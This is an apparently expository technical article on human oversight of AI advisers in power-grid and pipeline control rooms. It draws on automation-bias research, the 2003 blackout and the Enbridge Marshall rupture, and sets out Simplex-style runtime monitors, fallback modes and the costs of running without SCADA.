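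Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that always worked, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

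People seem to watch automation less closely when it has a steady record of success. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993), participants supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. They noticed 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. They noticed nearly all the failures when supervising the monitor was their only task, but control-room operators almost always have other tasks.

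Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group classified 82% correctly when the rating was right and 46% when it was wrong.

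Relying on automation for a long time can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. For a grid operator, the comparable skills are estimating flows and noticing an implausible reading.

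A medical study suggests that such losses may appear within months (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). It compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

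None of these experiments took place in a power or pipeline control room. Operating experience is also limited, at least for contingency analysis. Anderson and colleagues found that utilities had few, if any, machine-learning tools for it in their control rooms, partly because the grid's layout changes too often for training data to stay valid. They also describe operators as sceptical of new technology. Operators may therefore distrust an AI adviser at first and rely on it too much only after a long run of good advice.

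### 14 August 2003: no alarms, so no problem

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two countries found that the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarms almost two hours before the grid collapsed and that its operators did not know it.

| Time | What happened | What the control rooms made of it |
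|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls. | Operators take the lack of alarms as a sign that all is well. |
| 14:27 | A line shared with the neighbouring utility AEP disconnects and reconnects. | AEP phones at 14:32. FirstEnergy has no alarm for the event and does not pursue it. |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server that runs the alarm program fails, then its backup. | Automatic pages alert the IT staff, who do not tell the operators. |
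| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects. | Neither FirstEnergy nor its reliability coordinator notices. |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again with confirmation from the substation. | FirstEnergy's operator repeats that there was no alarm. |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree. | The reliability coordinator phones at 15:36 about an overload. |
| 15:41 | The shared line disconnects for good. | At 15:42 an operator tells IT that nothing seems to be updating. |
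| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure spreads. | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing one event. When its server failed, the program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the first server at 15:08. They believed they had solved the problem because their diagnostics showed that all programs were running, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

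The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the disconnected lines by searching their own screens, but they saw no reason to. The screens were also slow at times, taking up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts of line flows and total load kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

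The missing alarms also made other people doubt correct evidence. After its second call, AEP treated its own fault records as a fluke. Some of the contradicting evidence was partly wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but reported the wrong line, and the operator's screen correctly showed power flowing on the line the crew named. Operators who find one such error may dismiss the whole report.

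#### The estimator that nobody had switched back on

FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have been able to warn it, but MISO's state estimator was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The problem began with the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the status and obtained a good solution at 13:00. He had switched off the estimator's automatic five-minute runs during the repair, and when he went to lunch he forgot to switch them back on.

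Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had failed, but the estimator's model still showed it in service, so the estimator could not reach a solution. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work before a phone call to the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, confirmed that the line was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third major line.

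FirstEnergy had 94 minutes between AEP's first call and the failure of the fourth line, but only 24 minutes remained when an operator recognised the computer problem. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of consumption around Cleveland and Akron before that failure could have averted the blackout, though elsewhere they cautioned that it may already have been too late by 15:46. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for such a cut and could disconnect few customers remotely.

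An AI assistant that summarised FirstEnergy's alarm log would not have helped, because it would have accurately reported that there had been no new alarms since 14:14. To help, it would have needed to compare the log with the line flows or with callers' reports.

### Marshall: an explanation that survived 17 hours

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how staff in the Edmonton control centre failed to recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice.

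Enbridge's leak-detection program compared the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it. It could raise false alarms during column separation, when a vapour bubble forms because oil does not fill the pipe. An analyst on each shift judged whether an alarm was valid.

The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared within seconds, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. Enbridge's procedures required emergency notifications when three such signs occurred together. But pressure also fluctuates during a normal shutdown, and the analyst attributed the leak alarm to column separation. The alarm then cleared because the program detects leaks from flow, which had stopped. This looked to the operators like confirmation that nothing was wrong, but the pressure at the Marshall pumping station stayed at zero.

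The next shift lead said nobody had told him about the leak alarm. At 4:04 a.m. his operator restarted the line, and new leak alarms appeared within minutes. A company rule allowed only ten minutes of pumping to resolve column separation, but staff pumped for an hour, using an unapproved draft procedure to justify the longer attempt. By the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal in Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping began.

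The operator wondered aloud whether the line was leaking, and his colleague in Sarnia had the same concern. The on-call supervisor accepted the analyst's explanation and approved a second start, which lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. At 10:16, a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager thought this was unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a spill, and he agreed to a third start.

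Residents had been calling 911 about a strong smell since 9:25 p.m. Firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none, but nobody called Enbridge until a gas company employee did at 11:17 a.m. the next day. The line had released about 843,000 gallons, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of that. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB report.

#### Why repeated alarms did not change anyone's mind

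Column separation was a reasonable first guess. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz says 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Column separation had also occurred on the line three times in the previous 12 months, most recently about a month before the rupture.

Suppose the odds of a leak are 1 to 99 when the only evidence is a leak alarm. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more likely it is with a leak than without one. If a lack of pressure after ten minutes of pumping is 50 times more likely with a leak, the odds become 50 to 99, or about a one in three chance. The 50 is invented, but the arithmetic shows why the pressure reading deserved more weight than another alarm. A second alarm from the same program adds little because, if the first was false, whatever caused it would probably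 cause another.

The analyst's reasoning was also partly circular. He called the alarms false because column separation makes the program unreliable, but some of the indications of column separation came from that program. Those indications were also less reliable than usual because a closed valve at another pumping station had left the program with pressures that were no longer live. The analyst corrected this only around the end of the first restart.

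Evidence from outside the program suggested a leak rather than column separation. The NTSB notes that the land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely, and that leak alarms on this line were rare. The lack of phone calls was weak evidence against a leak, because the rupture was in a wetland and people who smelled oil called 911 instead of the control centre in Canada.

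### What a display or an AI adviser must show

The two accidents suggest five things that an operator needs to see next to a reading or a recommendation.

| What to show | What went wrong without it | What an operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| The age of each value | FirstEnergy's charts drew an old value as a steady line. | "412 MW at 14:05, no update for 15 minutes" |
| The source of each value | Enbridge's leak program used pressures that were not live. | "Measured at the north substation", "estimated" or "entered by hand" |
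| Disagreement between sources | FirstEnergy compared the missing alarm with AEP's report, but not with its own line measurements. | Both readings side by side, without an average |
| What the advice depends on | Enbridge's staff did not ask what would rule out column separation. | The value at which the advice would change |
| Whether the tool is working | FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled, and MISO's automatic runs were off. | "Last successful run 13:00, next run overdue" |

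The earlier example of lines A and B shows how the fourth item could work. The assistant reported that line A would stay 30 MW below its limit after the loss of line B. It could add: "This assumes 250 MW on line A. Above 280 MW, losing line B would overload line A." The operator would then know which measurement to check and how large an error would invalidate the advice. If the flow can rise by 20 MW a minute, it could reach 280 MW in 90 seconds, so a reading that old may no longer support the advice.

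When an adviser attributes an alarm to a cause such as column separation, the adviser should also name the main alternative and a test that can tell the two apart. At Marshall, the adviser could have warned that a rupture would also trigger the alarm, and that missing volume and continuing low pressure after ten minutes of pumping would suggest a rupture.

A stalled program cannot report its own failure, so another program has to check it. For alarms, the second program could create a harmless test event every minute and verify that it reaches the operator's screen, which tests the whole path. FirstEnergy's diagnostics checked only that the alarm program was running.

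### Would more information make alarm overload worse?

Operators already receive more alarms than they can read. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of an alarm flood on a power grid. If every stale value and every disagreement raised another alarm, the important ones would be even harder to find.

In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to an investigation published in 1997 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The control system displayed most of its alarms as high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose among them.

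Industry guidance therefore sets targets for the number of alarms. *Alarm Systems*, known as EEMUA 191 after the engineering association that publishes it, classes an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, it classes fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. Kroposki's flood amounts to 167 alarms in ten minutes, or about 56 per operator for a team of three. The targets are based largely on experience in process plants, so they are only a rough guide for a grid control room. Meeting them also does not prove that the remaining alarms are the right ones.

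Most of the information in the table above, such as the age and source of a value, can be displayed without an alarm. A disagreement needs an alarm only if it could change a decision. If the two meters on line A read 250 and 255 MW, the advice is the same with either reading, but if they read 250 and 290 MW, one reading supports the advice and the other contradicts it.

Grouping related alarms also helps. When a link to a substation fails and 200 values become stale, one alarm about the link is more useful than 200 separate ones. In 2003, MISO's operators received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers but had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. A single message that the line was out of service would have been easier to recognise.

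Grouping alarms by their presumed cause is riskier. At Marshall, a program that grouped all the alarms under "column separation" would have hidden the evidence of a rupture. An AI tool that ranks or summarises alarms poses the same risk. A safer design groups alarms by facts, such as a shared link or line, labels any suggested cause as a guess, and keeps the original alarms one click away. It should also raise the alarms' priority when new evidence does not fit the suggested cause.

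### What a human approval can check, and how quickly

Designers of control-room AI often rely on the operator as the final safeguard. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) states that the final decision belongs to the operator, not the AI. The protection this gives depends on what the operator can check before time runs out.

Suppose an adviser is wrong in a share *p* of its recommendations. The operator checks a share *s* of them against independent evidence, and each check exposes an error with probability *c*. The share of recommendations that are wrong and still get approved is

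*p* × (1 − *s* × *c*).

With *p* = 2%, *s* = 30% and *c* = 90%, this is 1.46%, so approval stops only about a quarter of the errors. Checking every recommendation would reduce the figure to 0.2%. But *c* is close to zero if the operator's screen and the adviser rely on the same frozen reading, as in the reservoir example.

Independent checks take time. The first and third times in this table are rough estimates.

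| Check | Time needed | Independent of the adviser's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental estimate from the screen | Less than a minute | No, if both use the same telemetry |
| New contingency analysis | Up to 5 minutes where it runs every 5 minutes | Usually not |
| Call to a neighbouring control centre | 2 to 5 minutes | Yes, if the neighbour has its own meter |
| Person on site | 25 minutes or more | Yes |

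The last figure comes from two accidents. At Marshall, an Enbridge employee confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the gas company's call. In Merrimack Valley, a technician reduced the gas flow about 24 minutes after the control room phoned for help. It can take much longer at remote sites.

Anderson and colleagues explain that operators on North American grids must correct violations of the most critical limits within 15 minutes. If a violation takes up to five minutes to appear in the analysis and power plants need another five to change their output, about five minutes remain for checking, which is enough for one phone call but not for a site visit. Workload reduces the time further. If an independent check takes four minutes, one operator with no other duties can make at most 15 an hour. If an adviser makes 20 recommendations an hour, the operator will approve some without checking them.

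Marshall was different because the operators had time to check. The line was due to stay shut for ten hours after the rupture, and waiting longer would have delayed deliveries but caused no spill. A visit to the area around the pumping station would have been worth making even if the chance of a leak was only 1 in 100. The operator, the shift lead and the supervisor all approved the second restart, but they relied on the same analyst, so their approvals were not independent.

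The way an adviser asks for approval can make an independent check less likely. Kroposki's slides give an example conversation with a proposed alarm assistant. The assistant reports that measurements have stopped arriving from many substations and asks whether to restart the link, yes or no. It then reports overloaded lines and asks whether to repeat the power-flow calculation. Finally, it reports falling frequency and asks whether to change power plant output. The slides do not report any tests with operators.

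These three questions carry very different risks. Repeating a calculation is harmless, although the result may rest on old data while the link is down. Changing plant output based on old data could make the frequency worse. Before answering the third question, the operator needs to know whether the frequency reading comes from one of the failed substations or from a meter in the control centre. If the screen offers only "yes" and "no", finding out takes extra effort at the busiest moment.

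Requiring an operator's approval protects best when waiting is safe and the operator has an independent source to consult. Before a pipeline restart, the system can keep the pumps off until someone has checked that source. When an overload will disconnect a power line within two minutes, refusing to act is also dangerous, and the operator has no time to investigate. For such cases, people have to decide in advance which actions the software may take and which measurements it may act on.

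## Monitors, limits and fallback to simpler control

A utility can decide in advance what should happen when its AI or its data is unreliable. In a fallback, the system switches to a simpler way of operating that the utility already trusts. The switch has to happen early enough, and the simpler method must not depend on whatever has failed.

### Two controllers and a monitor

The best-known design for this is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, the computer scientist Lui Sha set out its principle in a 2001 paper titled "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex has three parts:

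1. An advanced controller runs the equipment in normal operation. It can be a neural network or any other program that is too complex to verify.
2. A simple controller stands by. It performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the equipment within its limits.
3. A monitor checks the state of the equipment and the advanced controller's next command, and selects which controller's commands reach the equipment.

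Engineers certify the monitor and the simple controller beforehand, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The safety case then doesn't depend on the advanced controller, so a utility could retrain its AI without repeating the whole proof.

Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance. Some adjust an unsafe command as little as necessary instead of switching controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 and the aircraft dived towards the Arizona desert. A conventional system without AI detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the "advanced controller" here, and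 the monitor did not need information about why he had stopped responding.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the monitor or the simple controller, which removes the protection. Critical equipment therefore also needs protection devices that depend on neither controller, such as relays on a power line, relief valves on a gas main or a float switch in a tank.

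### When the switch has to begin

A monitor that waits until the equipment reaches a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that are within the limits now from the smaller set of states in which the simple controller can keep them there. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver can stop it in time. If a car can brake at *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, it can still stop as long as its speed *v* satisfies

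*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With *a* = 8 m/s² and *d* = 25 m, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The monitor has to switch to braking before the car exceeds that speed, while the car can still stop within 25 m.

A monitor can test this condition in two ways. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states beforehand, so the monitor only checks whether the next state is among them. The check is fast, but the calculation becomes very difficult for complex equipment and tends to leave out some safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the simple controller from the next state onwards. It accepts the advanced controller's command only if the simulated equipment stays within its limits and ends in a state where it can safely remain. This method needs an accurate model and correct starting measurements.

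If a monitor classifies too many safe states as unsafe, it will switch to a simpler controller too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced this problem by calculating recoverable regions for many conditions in advance and combining those that fit the current situation. Their monitor can also choose among several simple controllers. They tested it on a path-following robot, where it maintained safety when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving. A check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so computing time is no obstacle, at least for a robot with few variables.

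A robot's safe final state is easy to name because the robot can stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can circle. A power grid is more like the aircraft, because its operators must keep supply and demand balanced while they switch to simpler tools.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an AI controller fills a water tank that overflows at 5.0 m. The level rises by 0.05 m a minute, six times as fast as in the earlier reservoir example. Once the level passes the monitor's threshold, the monitor needs 5 minutes to confirm this, and an operator needs another 10 minutes to take over and stop the inflow. The highest possible threshold is

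limit − rate × (detection time + handover time) = 5.0 − 0.05 × (5 + 10) = 4.25 m.

The monitor will confirm the problem when the water is at 4.50 m, and the inflow will stop when the water is at 5.0 m. This leaves no margin, so a real threshold would have to be lower.

The calculation should use the fastest rate that the AI could cause during those 15 minutes, not the current rate. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of this kind, which sets the margin by multiplying the fastest possible rate of change by the length of one time step. The following figures are illustrative.

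| Situation | Highest threshold |
|---|---|
| Inflow of 0.05 m a minute, 15 minutes in total | 4.25 m |
| The same, but the inlet valve takes 4 more minutes to close, at a steady pace | 4.15 m |
| The AI can start a second pump and double the inflow | 3.50 m |
| Double inflow, but automatic detection and handover take 1 minute each | 4.80 m |

If the monitor ran every second and could stop the inflow instantly, a margin of about a millimetre would be enough. Most of the unused space in the tank is therefore needed because detection and handover are slow.

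### A level sensor that reads low

The threshold protects the tank only if the level reading is right. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.5 m too low:

| Time | True level | Displayed level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 4.25 m | 3.75 m | The fallback should start but doesn't |
| 10 min | 4.75 m | 4.25 m | The level passes the threshold on the display |
| 15 min | 5.00 m | 4.50 m | The monitor confirms it, and the tank begins to overflow |
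| 25 min | 5.00 m | 4.50 m | The operator takes over after 10 minutes of overflow |

If the reading had instead frozen at 3.5 m, the fallback would never start.

The simple controller may not help either. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. In such a design, a simple controller set to fill to 4.6 m would get the same 4.5 m reading and keep the pumps running while water poured over the rim.

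Comparing the level with the pumped volume would reveal the frozen reading but not the constant error, because a sensor that always reads 0.5 m low still shows the correct rise of 0.05 m a minute. A float switch fixed to the tank wall at 4.0 m would reveal both faults in this example. When the water reaches the switch, the display shows 3.5 m with either fault, and the monitor can start the fallback at once. Even if the full 15 minutes then pass, the water will reach only 4.75 m.

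The simple controller also has to stop using the faulty sensor. It could instead use two float switches, starting the pumps when the water falls below 3.0 m and stopping them when it reaches 4.0 m. This is crude, but it needs neither the level sensor nor a link to the control centre.

A separate switch at 4.8 m, wired directly to the pumps, would be the last protection. It would leave 4 minutes for the pumps to stop, or 2 minutes at double inflow. The switch's height matters as much as its independence. At Taum Sauk, for example, the probes sat above the lowest parts of the wall.

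### The same condition for advice on a grid

When an AI only advises operators, it sends no commands for a monitor to replace, so the monitor can only withhold the advice or mark it as unreliable. Operators then use conventional contingency analysis and written procedures. Switching to this fallback still requires the grid to be in a state that operators can manage with those methods.

Suppose a line can carry 500 MW for 5 minutes after a neighbouring line fails, but only 460 MW for 15 minutes. Operators can relieve the overload within 5 minutes with the AI adviser, but need 15 without it. If the adviser becomes unavailable while they are running the grid so that the flow after a failure would be 500 MW, they have to lower that flow by 40 MW. At 4 MW a minute, this takes 10 minutes, during which a line failure could cause an overload that they cannot relieve in time. They could avoid this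 risk by never planning for more than 460 MW, but they would lose part of the AI's benefit.

*Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) explains that communications let American utilities use existing lines more heavily, with smaller stability margins. If communications fail, operators have to reduce power transfers to keep the grid reliable.

### Four operating modes

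A control room's AI needs modes between fully on and off, because a single stale reading is less serious than the loss of SCADA. The table shows one possible series of modes for a grid, with illustrative thresholds. The age limit of 2.5 minutes comes from the earlier example of a flow that changes by 20 MW a minute. "Key readings" are those that a current recommendation depends on.

| Mode | Role of the AI | Move down to this mode if any of these applies | Move up from this mode if all of these apply |
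|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI support | It informs and recommends | – | – |
| Restricted advice | It informs and marks doubtful values, but makes no recommendation that depends on them | A key reading is more than 75 seconds old; two sources for it differ by more than 20 MW; no other measurement can check it any longer | For 15 minutes, all key readings have been fresh, in agreement and checkable |
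| Conventional tools only | None. Operators use SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis as far as these still work | A key reading is more than 2.5 minutes old; two sources differ by more than 50 MW; part of the network is unobservable | For 30 minutes, none of these has applied; the state estimator has solved six times in a row; an operator agrees |
| Local or manual operation | None. Station controllers and field crews run the equipment | SCADA has failed; operators cannot tell which of its data are right | For 60 minutes, SCADA has worked; crews have confirmed that breaker positions match the screen; the shift supervisor agrees |

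The observability limit has to override the AI's output, because a learned estimator still produces estimates for an unobservable area. Operators in the third mode may then have only SCADA readings and simple outage calculations for that area.

The modes can apply to one function or one region at a time. If the link to a substation fails, the AI may have to stop recommending actions on nearby lines, but it can still forecast demand elsewhere. A severe failure can also skip intermediate modes. Loss of SCADA, for example, moves the system directly from full AI support to local operation.

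*Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), argues that AI should receive more autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action decided in advance and a person responsible for escalation. Software can move down the ladder without approval, because waiting would use up the time that the switching condition protects, but someone must still be responsible for finding the cause.

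### Why the return needs a stricter test

If the AI resumed control as soon as the conditions that triggered the fallback ended, the system could switch back and forth many times. Suppose the tank's simple controller takes over at 4.25 m and lowers the level. If the AI returns at 4.24 m, the level could reach 4.25 m again after 12 seconds. If the AI returns only at 3.5 m, that will take at least 15 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching can wear out equipment. They call a system "latched" if it stays with the simple controller until it meets a separate condition for release. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets such a condition, allowing the return only when the system is safe and stable.

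An unreliable link has the same effect on an adviser. If the link fails for 2 minutes in every 10, an adviser without a waiting period will change modes 12 times an hour. With the ladder's 15-minute rule, it will move to restricted advice once and stay there until the link is repaired.

Switching from the AI to simpler control too early usually loses some efficiency, but switching back too early can put a faulty program in control again. One bad reading is enough to justify leaving the AI, but other faults may remain after a good reading comes in. After an outage, a remote terminal unit (RTU) may first send the values it stored during the outage, so newly arrived readings can be out of date.

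The AI may need time to recover after its data feed returns. A forecasting model that uses the last two hours of readings will have a gap in its input for two hours after a 20-minute outage ends. A 15-minute waiting period is then too short unless the model's designers have shown that it copes with the gap.

### What nine government agencies recommend

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote it with partners that include the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cybersecurity authorities. The guidance is voluntary and does not replace existing regulations.

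The agencies recommend that infrastructure operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance and safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. Safety and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies advise caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggest limiting such control unless a person is involved. When AI does change control logic, safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors can trigger human intervention. The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because the models are unreliable and can invent information.

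When buying AI products, utilities should ask vendors whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, because otherwise a broken link could disable the AI. They should also secure the right to disable its AI features, or they could have no way to switch off a faulty function.

The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, which is reasonable for a document that covers both dams and power grids. Its example threshold applies to the AI's outputs, which can look normal when the inputs are stale or wrong. A utility therefore also needs limits on the inputs, such as those in the ladder. The agencies recommend that operators log and monitor both inputs and outputs, which provides a basis for these limits.

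### Running a grid without SCADA or an EMS

In the last fallback, operators have neither AI nor their usual conventional tools. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of transmission companies, calls operating this way a "spare tire". Its *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) covers a case in which several regions lose their primary and backup control systems for several days.

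NATF identified 11 capabilities that operators would need and asked a limited number of companies to rank them. External voice communication ranked first and internal voice communication second, followed by calculating the area control error and reading frequency. State estimation and contingency analysis ranked eighth, and load and wind forecasting ranked last. In such an emergency, a utility could therefore probably do without AI forecasts more easily than without voice communication.

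People with telephones and trucks cannot fully replace SCADA. NATF lists four limits:

- The grid runs less efficiently and less reliably.
- A utility cannot keep this up indefinitely.
- It needs the same staff who would be repairing the failed systems.
- Existing procedures may not cover such a long event in detail.

#### Restoring power after a blackout

FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC studied how eight utilities would restore power after a blackout if SCADA or the EMS had also failed (FERC, 2017). All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. The utilities were volunteers, and the study team had sought experienced companies with a reputation for competence, so others may be less well prepared. The finding also rests on plans and interviews rather than an actual restoration under these conditions.

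Without SCADA, crews at the substations would operate switches and report voltages by phone. Under one utility's plan, crews would staff some substations around the clock, visit others on fixed routes, and inspect the rest only when necessary. Power plants would measure and control the frequency themselves. In the early stages, operators could do without state estimation because engineers have already studied the planned steps offline.

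The utilities doubted that all their backup phones would work well, because mobile networks could be overloaded, satellite capacity might be limited, and the delay on satellite calls makes conversation harder. FERC recommends restoration drills that use the backup equipment and include the loss of normal communications. Some utilities also have a separate program that calculates the area control error from data sent over backup links.

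Utilities also said they might keep restored areas separate for longer if SCADA was still unavailable or nobody knew whether the cause of a cyberattack had been removed. A second failure would then black out a smaller area.

#### The backup control centre

NERC's mandatory standard EOP-008 covers the loss of a control centre. It requires a backup that does not depend on the primary centre and can take over fully within two hours. The operating plan must also cover the risks during the changeover.

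A backup centre that needs two hours to take over can be too slow for a stressed grid. In August 2003, FirstEnergy had only 94 minutes to act after AEP's first call. Operators therefore also need tools they can use immediately, such as a phone line to a neighbouring utility whose SCADA still works.

### What equipment should do when it loses contact

Equipment that loses contact with the control centre can continue only with the rules it already has. Guttromson and colleagues expect local controls, such as a power plant's voltage regulator and speed governor, to remain in service even if all wide-area communications fail. They recommend moving every generator that can do so to droop control, in which the generator adjusts its output to the frequency it measures itself:

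change in output / rated output = −(change in frequency / normal frequency) / droop

A drop from 60 to 59.94 Hz is a change of 0.1%. With a typical droop of 5%, a 500 MW generator responds by raising its output by 2% of its capacity, or 10 MW. Generators across the grid share the adjustment this way without exchanging messages. Droop control stops the frequency from falling further but doesn't return it to exactly 60 Hz.

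It also does not account for the lines between the generators. Guttromson and colleagues simulated the grid of western North America at peak load and randomly changed each plant's output by up to 15%, keeping total generation and consumption constant. These changes can overload important lines even when the frequency looks normal. The researchers therefore suggest that grid operators continuously prepare emergency schedules and send them to the plants, so that each plant has a recent one to follow when communications fail.

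A stored schedule can also limit the harm from an AI's last command. Suppose an AI controller orders a battery to charge at 50 MW because wind power is plentiful, and then the link fails. If the command has no end time, the battery may still be charging when the wind drops and the grid needs power. If the command expires after 15 minutes, the battery can switch to a default, such as staying idle except to respond to local frequency. IEEE 2030.5, a protocol for solar systems and batteries, supports this with timed commands and default settings that apply when no command is active.

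The best default depends on the equipment. A generator that shuts down when it loses contact is safe by itself, but if hundreds do so because one telecom network has failed, they can cause a blackout. Engineers therefore have to consider the whole group as well as each device when choosing defaults.

### What fallback costs

#### Needless switches

Each check that can trigger a fallback can also trigger one by mistake. If a monitor checks 200 readings every minute and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, it will trigger about 1,050 needless fallbacks a year, or about three a day. If each lasts 30 minutes and they don't overlap, the AI will be out of use for 6% of the year.

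Requiring two failed checks in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms if the checks failed independently, but in practice they often don't. It would also add a minute to the detection time, so the tank's threshold would have to fall from 4.25 to 4.20 m.

Too many false alarms can lead people to switch off a protection system altogether. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16's automatic recovery system, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not seem premature if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A control room could similarly compare its thresholds with the point at which experienced operators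 would stop trusting the data.

The F-16 system also stays passive if a subsystem it needs has failed, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This works because the pilot is still flying. If an AI is running the pumps, a passive monitor would leave the AI unsupervised, so stale data in the monitor should be enough to trigger the fallback.

#### Manual operation that nobody practises

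Operators get less practice working without AI as it improves. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails, and recommend training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. One utility in the FERC study planned to use line and construction crews to monitor substations, and found in an exercise that these crews also needed regular refresher training.

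Manual operation also needs many people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. If each person works five shifts, each post needs 4.2 people, so 30 substations require 126. If each substation phones in its readings every 15 minutes and a call takes one minute, the control room needs at least two people answering calls full time. Even then, the readings are up to 15 minutes old, while SCADA normally updates them every few seconds.

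#### Fallbacks that fail with the AI

A fallback can be simple, well tested and still useless if it needs the same data as the AI.

| Fallback | Protects against | Can fail together with the AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional contingency analysis | Errors in the AI model | The telemetry is wrong or missing |
| Backup control centre | Fire or server failure at the main centre | A sensor, an RTU or a shared telecom line has failed |
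| Local controller at a station | Loss of the link to the control centre | The station's own sensor is wrong |
| Crew on site with a phone | Failure of SCADA or its sensors | The phone network is down, or the crew cannot reach the site |

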